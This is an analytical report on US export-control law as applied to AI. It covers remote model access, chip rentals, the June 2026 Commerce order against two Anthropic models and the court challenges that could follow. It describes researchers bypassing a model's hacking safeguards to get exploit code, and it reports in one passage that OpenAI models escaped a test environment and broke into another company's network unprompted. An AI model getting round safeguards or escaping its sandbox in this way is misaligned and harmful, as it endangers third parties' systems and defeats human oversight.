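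Just Security recommends strict rules for the most sensitive technologies and looser rules for others, which would also suit a safety purpose. BIS could concentrate on a short list of technologies, such as those for equipment used to make biological weapons, and require developers to show that their models rarely help with them. But the theory would not protect against misuse by Americans in the United States, because sending them an answer is not an export. It also has little to do with loss of control, since an AI system could escape its operators without revealing any controlled technology.

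### Using a model over the internet

In June 2026 the Commerce Department went beyond individual answers and required a license for any foreign person's access to two Anthropic models. That raised the question of whether using a model is an export. When someone in Paris sends a question to a model running in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only the answer goes to Paris.

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it took the same position in opinions from 2011 and 2014. All three were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes the same position for software. A company that ran a program on an American server could let foreigners use it, as long as they could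 not download it and did not receive any code, license key or controlled technology.

Harvard Law Review adds two arguments from the regulations. First, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that technology is released only when it is actually revealed, not merely because someone could theoretically access it or briefly sees an item. A person who chats with a model learns nothing about its weights or design. Second, BIS excludes object code from the deemed export rule, even though a skilled engineer can reverse engineer it into something like the source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of learning from a model's answers should not make access to the model one.

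The object code argument is weaker than it looks because the exclusion applies only to releases inside the United States. A company that sends object code abroad is still exporting software. The exclusion therefore helps a foreign engineer in Boston more than a customer in Paris, whose best defense is that they received no software.

#### Arguments for treating access as an export

One argument for the government rests on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models in this way. If a laboratory can copy much of what a model does without receiving its weights, the distinction between access and transfer matters less in practice.

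However, a distilled model has its own weights, trained by someone else, and may lack many of the original's abilities. Most customers also never attempt distillation, so the argument would support a control on customers who send suspiciously large numbers of questions much better than a control on everyone abroad.

The other argument is that some answers are controlled technology, so letting foreigners use the model will lead to illegal exports. Rozenshtein thinks the definition of technology arguably covers such answers, such as ones that help with a cyberattack. He adds that to justify a ban on all foreign access, officials would also need to show that the company's filters are too weak to block the dangerous answers. They would have to support that factual claim for each model. The argument also conflicts with the 2016 rule, since BIS would be restricting access to answers that the model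 has not yet written.

The case against treating access as an export is stronger than the case for it. BIS can withdraw its advisory opinions and rewrite its definition of release, but it is still bound by the statute, which defines an export as sending an item abroad or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person. A user's access to a model does neither, unless the model's answer is itself controlled technology.

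The Treasury Department has more explicit power over services than Commerce does. Its Russia sanctions already restrict some cloud services, according to a Harvard Law Review essay. But those sanctions rest on IEEPA, and the essay expresses doubt that Commerce could apply Treasury's reading of that law to a different statute.

Congress may settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 Act so that BIS could regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that BIS needs additional authority. The bill would probably apply to closed models as well as chips, because unpublished weights are subject to the EAR even when they need no license. It would not give BIS power over American customers.

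### Renting chips in foreign data centers

BIS acted on rented chips without waiting for Congress. Exporters already needed a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's data center abroad, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that they still did, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). But the same Chinese company could rent the same chips from a data center in Malaysia or Singapore without a license. McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed International, a data center company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling this kind of access to Chinese companies.

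The rule in force since November 19, 2026 closes part of this gap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. It was meant to bring the controls on remote access closer to those on chip shipments.

The rule requires a license for the chips if the exporter knows that the data center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS reviews each application on its merits. The rule does not treat remote access itself as an export.

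A data center that later begins renting to such customers needs a license at that point, because the Act counts a change in an item's end use as an in-country transfer. This applies even if the chips stay in the same rack. BIS therefore has a statutory basis for requiring a license without arguing that computing power is an item. An operator could object that its use has not changed, since it rented out chips before and still does. BIS would answer that its regulations have long distinguished uses by who benefits from them.

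The threshold is low enough to restrict the training of large models. Roughly 760 H100 chips, at about 15,800 TPP each, reach it. Running at 40% of full speed, they would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a Chinese company that stays under the limit at one data center cannot train one of the largest models there. BIS also adds together "linked" data centers, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources and balance work as one. A customer could still rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected providers. That would be a poor way to train a large model, but it could be enough to run a finished one for many users.

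BIS closed another route by barring exporters from ignoring small amounts of American content. If a foreign company builds covered chips into its own product, the license requirement still applies to those chips.

The treatment of existing customers is less certain. A data center that was already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions." BIS is threatening to cut off the next shipment of chips, which may be easier than proving that the earlier deal broke the law. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about these deals significant but open to challenge.

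The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for a user, because they do not pose the same threat. The exception matters for safety because it means a license requirement can depend on what kind of system the chips will run. BIS could in principle require a license for a foreign data center that will host very large training runs without requiring one for hospitals. It could also control access through license conditions, as in its January 2026 chip rule, which required buyers to screen their customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

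The method applies only to chips that someone exports or transfers abroad, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. It would also do little to control access to American models, since a laboratory can serve customers around the world from servers in the United States. If the laboratory stored its weights on servers in Tokyo, BIS could require a license for the weights and limit who may use them there, but it would first have to restore a control on weights.

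### The exemption for informational materials

An exemption that Congress wrote to protect the exchange of ideas could limit even a well-designed control on models. Since 1988, IEEPA has barred the President from restricting trade in publications, films and other "informational materials." Congress rewrote this exemption in 1994, according to the notes in the U.S. Code, and it now covers information in any format, including compact disks, artworks and news feeds.

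The EAR are also subject to this limit. Section 4813(b) of the 2018 Act forbids the government to use the Act's export control powers on items that IEEPA's exceptions protect, apart from a special rule for donated goods. Section 4817(b) repeats the limit for emerging technologies. BIS therefore cannot avoid the exemption by relying on its general licensing powers instead of section 4817. The Harvard Law Review essay overlooks the statute when it describes the limit as one that the EAR lack.

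How far the exemption applies to AI is uncertain, and the answer may differ for each object:

- Weights are information in a digital format and exist before anyone exports them. But Congress's examples are things that people read, watch or listen to, and weights are closer to a machine part.
- A model's answer is usually text, which looks much more like a publication. However, Treasury has read the exemption as covering only materials that already exist, and a model writes its answer after the customer asks.
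- Access to a model is a service. A customer of Anthropic that sued over the June 2026 order nevertheless argued that the models and their answers are informational materials.

The customer can point to *TikTok v. Trump* and *Marland v. Trump*, in which two federal judges blocked parts of President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. The government said it was restricting only business services. The judges found that it was probably restricting users' videos indirectly, which the exemption also forbids.

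The government can point out that the exemption does not protect exports that were controlled under the national security section of the 1979 Act, or under its foreign policy section if the control promoted nonproliferation or counterterrorism. Without this exception, "information" might cover the blueprints for a missile guidance system, and BIS could hardly control technology at all.

Congress repealed most of the 1979 Act in 2018 but left the reference to it in place. Read literally, the exception now covers nothing, because BIS no longer controls anything under the old law. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would defeat much of the 2018 Act and because courts often treat a reference to a specific law as surviving that law's repeal. The old wording would then determine which controls the exception protects. A license requirement meant to keep pathogen-design models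 from terrorists would fit that wording well. One meant to prevent loss of control over AI, and justified only by general foreign policy, would fit neither part of it, so it would be the most exposed to this exemption.

The ENFORCE Act, the failed 2024 bill on AI exports, would have fixed the reference by changing it from the 1979 Act to the 2018 Act, according to a summary from the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The committee also claimed that BIS lacked clear authority over AI systems, and that a leading American company could sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a license.

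That accurately described the control list in 2024, but the committee went too far in adding that BIS had "no way" to respond. BIS could already send a letter to an individual company, and in January 2025 it controlled closed weights under the existing Act. Nobody tested that control in court, because BIS never enforced it.

The bill would also have let BIS regulate Americans' work on certain AI systems. The committee gave the example of requiring leading laboratories to carry out security checks before working with laboratories linked to the Chinese military. This could have been the most useful part of the bill for safety, because BIS could have used it even when nothing was exported.

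## What happened when Commerce restricted two AI models in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person its two newest models, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone that night. Commerce lifted the requirement 18 days later, after Anthropic had added a safeguard and made several promises. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the US government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a leading AI model.

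### An executive order and a new model

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an order that seemed to rule out anything like it. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says Trump dropped a planned 90-day window after industry leaders objected that it would slow them down.

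In section 3(c), Trump wrote that nothing in that section authorized a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. He disclaimed only a licensing power based on that section, which is a narrower promise than the one critics later accused the administration of breaking. In section 5 he preserved the powers that agencies already had by law, which include export controls. The June 12 letter was hard to reconcile with the spirit of the order but did not clearly violate its text.

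Anthropic announced its strongest model, Mythos, in April but kept it from the public. It said the model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Under a program called Glasswing, it gave Mythos to 12 American companies so they could repair their own systems, and then to about 40 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the program strained relations with the government. Anthropic proposed a further 111 organizations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved the list. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China, and Anthropic cut off its access when officials asked. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next release.

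On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block hacking requests. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected.

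### The bypass and the letter

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards almost immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

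The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat," with no further details.

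The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes its main demand, that Anthropic get a license before any export of the models, including deemed exports, to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located." Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not mention the bypass.

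Lutnick had not restricted American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. The letter may not have required cutting off foreign users either. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former policy adviser at Commerce, called the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all," according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. He was referring to the unsettled question of whether using a model over the internet is an export.

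### Two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will serve, or reach, the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

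Lawyers pointed out that section 744.22 concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but called a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The Harvard Law Review essay on the order added that Lutnick never explained which military intelligence uses the models would serve.

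The government could answer that section 744.22 also covers diversion. A Chinese officer could open an account through a front company in Portugal without Anthropic knowing. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide license requirement for almost any online service. It would also apply to Americans, who could pass the model's answers to a foreign government as easily as a Portuguese company could.

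The other ground, section 4817, has no such list of countries, so it fits a worldwide requirement better. But it is slower to use, because section 4817(a) calls for several departments to identify the technology first, with public comment. Section 744.22 requires nothing similar. In a single letter, Commerce claimed both the speed of section 744.22 and the worldwide reach of section 4817.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended this at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on July 14. S&P Global (2026) reported his testimony that the order had gone through no interagency review and that none was required. He said that for is-informed letters, "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for a license. That is a good answer for section 744.22, but it doesn't settle the matter for section 4817, because identifying an emerging technology is a different procedure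 from deciding whether to grant a license. Commerce could point to its earlier rounds of public comment, but it opened those in 2018 and 2020, years before either model existed.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress had already raised the problem in a June 18 letter to Lutnick, published as the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the process in section 4817, what evidence supported the military intelligence finding, and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

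### How Commerce lifted the order

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Its technical staff met officials in Washington almost every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. By June 16, the talks had reached an impasse.

The access that users had at each stage was as follows:

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
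| June 9 | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | A government-approved list of US organizations |
| July 1 | The public, worldwide | Approved US organizations, with more to follow |

On June 26, Lutnick sent another letter, which lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 for the organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fortune (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time." Mythos 5 thus came back before Fable 5, which had more safeguards. This order makes sense if officials were relying on knowing who the users were, since every Mythos 5 customer was on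 a list and anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

Commerce removed the requirement for both models on June 30. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the commitments that Lutnick gave as his reason:

- Anthropic would proactively detect and address security risks.
- It would cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It would report malicious activity to the government.

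Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the license requirement "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments," Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. In its own list of commitments, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to new models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, set up joint research teams supplied with computing power, and work toward a voluntary industry-wide standard.

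These promises are not license conditions, because Commerce lifted the license requirement without granting a license. They probably cover more than a license could. A license for Fable 5 would govern exports of that model, but Anthropic also promised cooperation on future models, and government testing before a broad release would protect Americans as well as foreigners. Commerce got these promises by threatening to cut off foreign users again. They are valuable to anyone who wants safety testing and has no statute requiring it, but they are hard to check because Commerce did not publish the terms or say how it would judge a breach.

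Anthropic made a modest technical fix by training a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic argued from the start that the finding was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on June 12, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration of an attack.

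Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, supported Anthropic after reading the Amazon report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic had given her the report, but her judgment matches the company's tests on other models.

Sacks said the same finding made a "cyber weapon" usable, and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. At the hearing, Kessler denied that the decision was "based on a phone call" and said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. When lawmakers asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

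The evidence favors Anthropic on this particular bypass, but the government still had a reasonable worry about future ones. Outsiders had found a bypass two days after the release, and Anthropic itself said that some jailbreaks were inevitable. If the underlying model had the capabilities Anthropic claimed for Mythos, the next bypass might be more serious. However, Lutnick did not make that argument in his letter, and it would apply to any company with a comparable model.

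### Safety, rivalry or punishment?

Observers have explained the order in three ways, and each explanation has facts behind it.

If Sacks is right, the restriction was a safety measure against a dangerous product. Anthropic had called models of this class too dangerous for general release, and an official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. But a rule based on nationality is poorly suited to that aim, because if Anthropic had been able to identify its American users, American criminals could have kept using Fable 5 with the flaw unfixed.

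Lutnick's stated reason suggests that rivalry was the motive. He wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. The dispute over the Korean company also fits this explanation. But Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries on its own, according to Axios, so the order mostly affected people in friendly countries. Trump also refused British prime minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption, Gizmodo reported. A control aimed at China would normally spare Britain, as the AI Diffusion Rule did.

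Others saw the order as pressure on a company that had fallen out with the government. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the military use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was challenging that in court when the letter came. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that other laboratories also offered models with advanced hacking abilities, so a consistent policy would have restricted those models too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggested that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining publicly what the threat was.

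Security concern was probably the main motive. The NSA reportedly wanted controls before anyone had found the bypass, and two weeks later officials also held back a model from OpenAI, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, sat beside Trump at the G7 summit that month. The earlier quarrel may help explain why officials threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties but made a request of OpenAI. Differences in the companies' conduct may also help explain it, if Sacks is right that Amodei refused to act. Lutnick's letter can't settle the question because it contains no technical finding to compare with the treatment of other companies.

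### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion's product depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

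Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of the company's lawyers as saying the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process." Because the case was dropped, Commerce kept its interpretation of the law without having to defend it. This could easily happen again, because a company that loses access wants it back quickly and Commerce can restore it before a judge rules.

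### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

On June 25, the day before Lutnick's second letter, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request came from the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI complied and began the release on June 26 with about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said that the company did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

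CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's experts waited in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released it publicly on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide on their own releases.

The official was formally right, since Commerce had sent OpenAI no letter. But OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, he replied that laboratories were by then aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread, according to S&P Global. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The threat was clear to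 later developers, but that description may overstate its effect on OpenAI, because a source said the company had been working with the administration on the release from before the order against Anthropic.

Government experts tested a very capable model before the public could use it, which resembles what many safety researchers want. However, neither companies nor the public can rely on this arrangement. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Swift (2026) reported in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler expected public, industry-wide rules for evaluating models.

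### Speed, secrecy and who lost access

Commerce went from Amazon's warning to a worldwide shutdown in about a day, while an ordinary license application can take 90 days. If a model were really helping people attack hospitals or power grids, that speed would save lives, and few other federal powers could match it. The shutdown worked because Anthropic runs its models on servers it controls and could switch them off. Commerce could not have recalled weights that people had already downloaded.

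The government acted quickly but gave almost no explanation. It did not publish the letter, though Bloomberg printed a copy four days later. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. The secrecy was also a safety problem, because other developers could not learn from the letter which flaw to look for in their own models.

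They also could not learn how safe a model had to be. Press accounts said that officials first wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which security experts consider impossible for any current model. The officials then settled for a classifier that blocks one known technique nearly all of the time. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale that would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easily someone could turn them into real attacks, and how hard they are to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would probably score low on the first criterion. A published standard of this kind would have let Commerce defend its decision, or shown that it was mistaken.

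The order cut off some people who were working on safety. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating the two Anthropic models when it lost access. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried officials. American cybersecurity teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

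Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. In an August 3 letter, five Democratic senators wrote that the stock price of a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List had roughly doubled after the shutdown, and that unpredictable restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). That would hurt American companies and move users to developers that Commerce cannot restrict by letter.

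A future order might affect fewer people. HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can identify which users are foreigners, it could obey a similar letter by blocking only them. Americans would keep access, including any who wanted to misuse the model.

The senators also described a July incident that such a letter could not have prevented. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their testing environment and broke into another company's network without being told to. OpenAI had not exported anything, so there was no transaction that Commerce could have required a license for.

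## Would the courts block a safety-based control?

Courts would probably uphold a safety-based limit on chip exports, but they would be more likely to block a license requirement for every foreign user of a model. Both predictions are uncertain, because no court appears to have ruled on an AI control under the 2018 Act. The Legion LegalTech suit came closest, but it ended without a ruling. The government starts with a large advantage, because Congress barred the kind of lawsuit companies normally use to challenge federal agencies.

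### The lawsuit Congress removed

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) governs how most federal agencies make decisions and how judges review them. Section 4821(a) of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from nearly all of it.

| Part of the APA | What it normally provides | Under the 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Section 553 | Public notice of a proposed rule, and a chance to comment | Not required, though section 4817 has its own comment period |
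| Sections 554–557 | A formal hearing inside the agency | Only before a civil penalty |
| Section 558 | A warning before an agency takes away a license | Not required |
| Sections 701–706 | A lawsuit in which a judge checks the agency's law, reasoning and evidence | Not available |

Suppose BIS limited Brazil to 50,000 chips and never explained why it had not chosen 500,000. Section 4821(a) would prevent a chip company from asking a judge to cancel the limit as arbitrary, which the APA would otherwise allow.

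Congress kept a political check in section 4821(c), which requires the President to notify one House committee and one Senate committee before amending the EAR, and to explain the proposed amendments. An is-informed letter does not amend any regulation, so Commerce can probably send one without telling either committee.

The exemption lets BIS respond quickly to a dangerous model, but it also protects badly reasoned controls, including those that use safety as a pretext.

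### The claims that remain

A company can still argue that a control violates the Constitution. After the government fined FedEx for shipping packages that contained restricted goods, FedEx argued that the rules forced it to "police the content of its packages" on an impossible scale and so deprived it of liberty and property without due process. According to Cremean, the trial judge found that the burdens were strictly economic, and asked only whether the rules were rationally related to a legitimate government interest. FedEx lost, and lost again on appeal in July 2022. A chip company that complained about lost sales would probably face the same lenient test, although free speech claims get closer scrutiny.

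A company can also argue that an agency exceeded the power Congress gave it, which lawyers call an ultra vires claim. The leading example under the 2018 Act is the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the case about the spinning mill that BIS put on the Entity List over alleged forced labor. (The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.) Judge Katsas wrote that a challenger must show three things:

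1. Congress ruled out ordinary review only by implication, not expressly.
2. The challenger has no other way to get a court to review the claim.
3. The agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory."

The government could argue that any challenge to an export control fails at step 1, because Congress explicitly ruled out APA review. Katsas instead decided the case at step 3, where only an extreme error counts, and added that judges owe the executive branch extra deference on foreign policy and national security. He compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass," a desperate long throw at the end of a football game.

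Three parts of his reasoning would matter for AI:

- If Congress neither authorized nor forbade an action specifically, the challenger loses. Changji argued that Congress had named some reasons for listing a company and so had excluded the rest. Katsas did not accept such an inference as a clear prohibition.
- An agency that breaks its own regulations may not have exceeded its power at all. Katsas doubted that such claims belong in this kind of lawsuit.
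- Judges will not check the facts. Changji complained that BIS had not given the "specific and articulable facts" that its own regulation requires, and Katsas declined to examine whether the explanation was good enough.

These points would have removed most of the objections to the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Lawyers' objection that section 744.22 concerns particular countries relied on a regulation, and Anthropic's objection that the bypass was minor raised a question of fact. The better claim was that Commerce skipped the process for identifying an emerging technology, because Congress put that process in the statute, at section 4817. Even then, the government could argue that the comment requirement is not clear enough to meet the *Changji* test.

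Courts are also slow. BIS listed Changji in July 2020, and the company was still on the list when the appeals court ruled in July 2022. Moloney (2025) proposes that the government voluntarily give listed companies a fact-based justification, which is sensible because judges will not require one.

A claim that the government exceeded its power is strongest against a fee. Congress forbade fees for export licenses, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In August 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell H20 chips to China if it paid the government 15 percent of the revenue, and he later set 25 percent for the faster H200. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published an argument that this was illegal and that companies and states could sue. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, the administration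 ended up collecting the 25 percent as an import tariff when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan for a security review. An export tax meant to slow the spread of chips would therefore be one of the easiest safety controls to defeat in court.

### What Loper Bright changes

For forty years, courts followed the 1984 *Chevron* decision and accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute allows (Mark and Scher).

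A company suing BIS can't rely directly on *Loper Bright*, which overturned *Chevron*, because the justices based the ruling on the APA's provisions for judicial review, and section 4821(a) removes those provisions for export controls. The company could argue that part of *Changji* is out of date, because Judge Katsas drew on older cases in which courts presumed that Congress leaves agencies to settle questions a statute doesn't answer. But the test he applied goes back to a 1958 labor case, long before *Chevron*, and courts' deference on foreign affairs doesn't come from *Chevron* either.

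*Loper Bright* would probably matter more in a criminal case. Willful violations of the 2018 Act carry up to 20 years in prison, and prosecutors would have to convince a judge that the law covered the defendant's conduct. If the defendant had let a customer in Paris use a model, the judge would have to decide whether that was an export. Judges may still give weight to an agency's view if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. BIS's view would fall short on consistency because its three advisory opinions on cloud computing pointed the other way, but few executives would risk prison to challenge it.

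### The tariff ruling

Challengers could also invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires the government to show clear authorization from Congress before claiming a power of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to read "best system of emission reduction" as permission to move the country's electricity generation away from coal.

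In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court considered whether the major questions doctrine applies to foreign affairs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country under IEEPA, which lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. On February 20, 2026, six justices held that this power does not include tariffs. Only three of them relied on the doctrine, as The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) points out.

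| Justices | Tariffs under IEEPA | Major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | Illegal | Applies, even though tariffs affect foreign affairs |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Illegal | Unnecessary, because an ordinary reading of the statute is enough |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Legal | Congress was clear, and the doctrine does not belong in foreign affairs cases |

The government asked for an exception for emergency laws. Chief Justice Roberts refused, partly because emergency powers tempt officials to find emergencies. His refusal hardly affects the 2018 Act, since BIS needs no emergency to use it. It would matter if a President used IEEPA to control something that BIS can't, such as a cloud service.

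Roberts rejected a foreign affairs exception to the doctrine for tariffs because the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress alone, but he left open what the rule should be for "other powers that implicate foreign affairs." Justice Gorsuch thought the doctrine might have less force where the President has constitutional powers of his own, such as command of the armed forces. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in dissent that the Court had never applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. He argued that Congress writes such laws broadly on purpose so that the President can adapt to events.

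### Does the ruling carry over to the 2018 Act?

Most of Roberts's reasoning about tariffs does not apply to export controls. He found no mention of tariffs or duties in IEEPA, but in the 2018 Act, Congress told the President to "control" exports and the Commerce Department to "require licenses." A license requirement for chips is a tool that Congress named, and the government has used such requirements on civilian goods since the 1940s.

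Challengers would still have two arguments. Gorsuch's exception depends on whether the President has independent power over the subject, and he listed the regulation of foreign commerce among the powers of Congress. The doctrine might therefore apply in full to a limit on ordinary commercial chip sales, at least in his view. Kavanaugh also warned that Roberts's reasoning would seem to prevent Presidents from imposing import quotas under IEEPA, and challengers could extend that reasoning to a compute cap on other countries, which is an export quota. BIS would answer that the 2018 Act, unlike IEEPA, explicitly lets it refuse licenses, and that it can set a quota that way.

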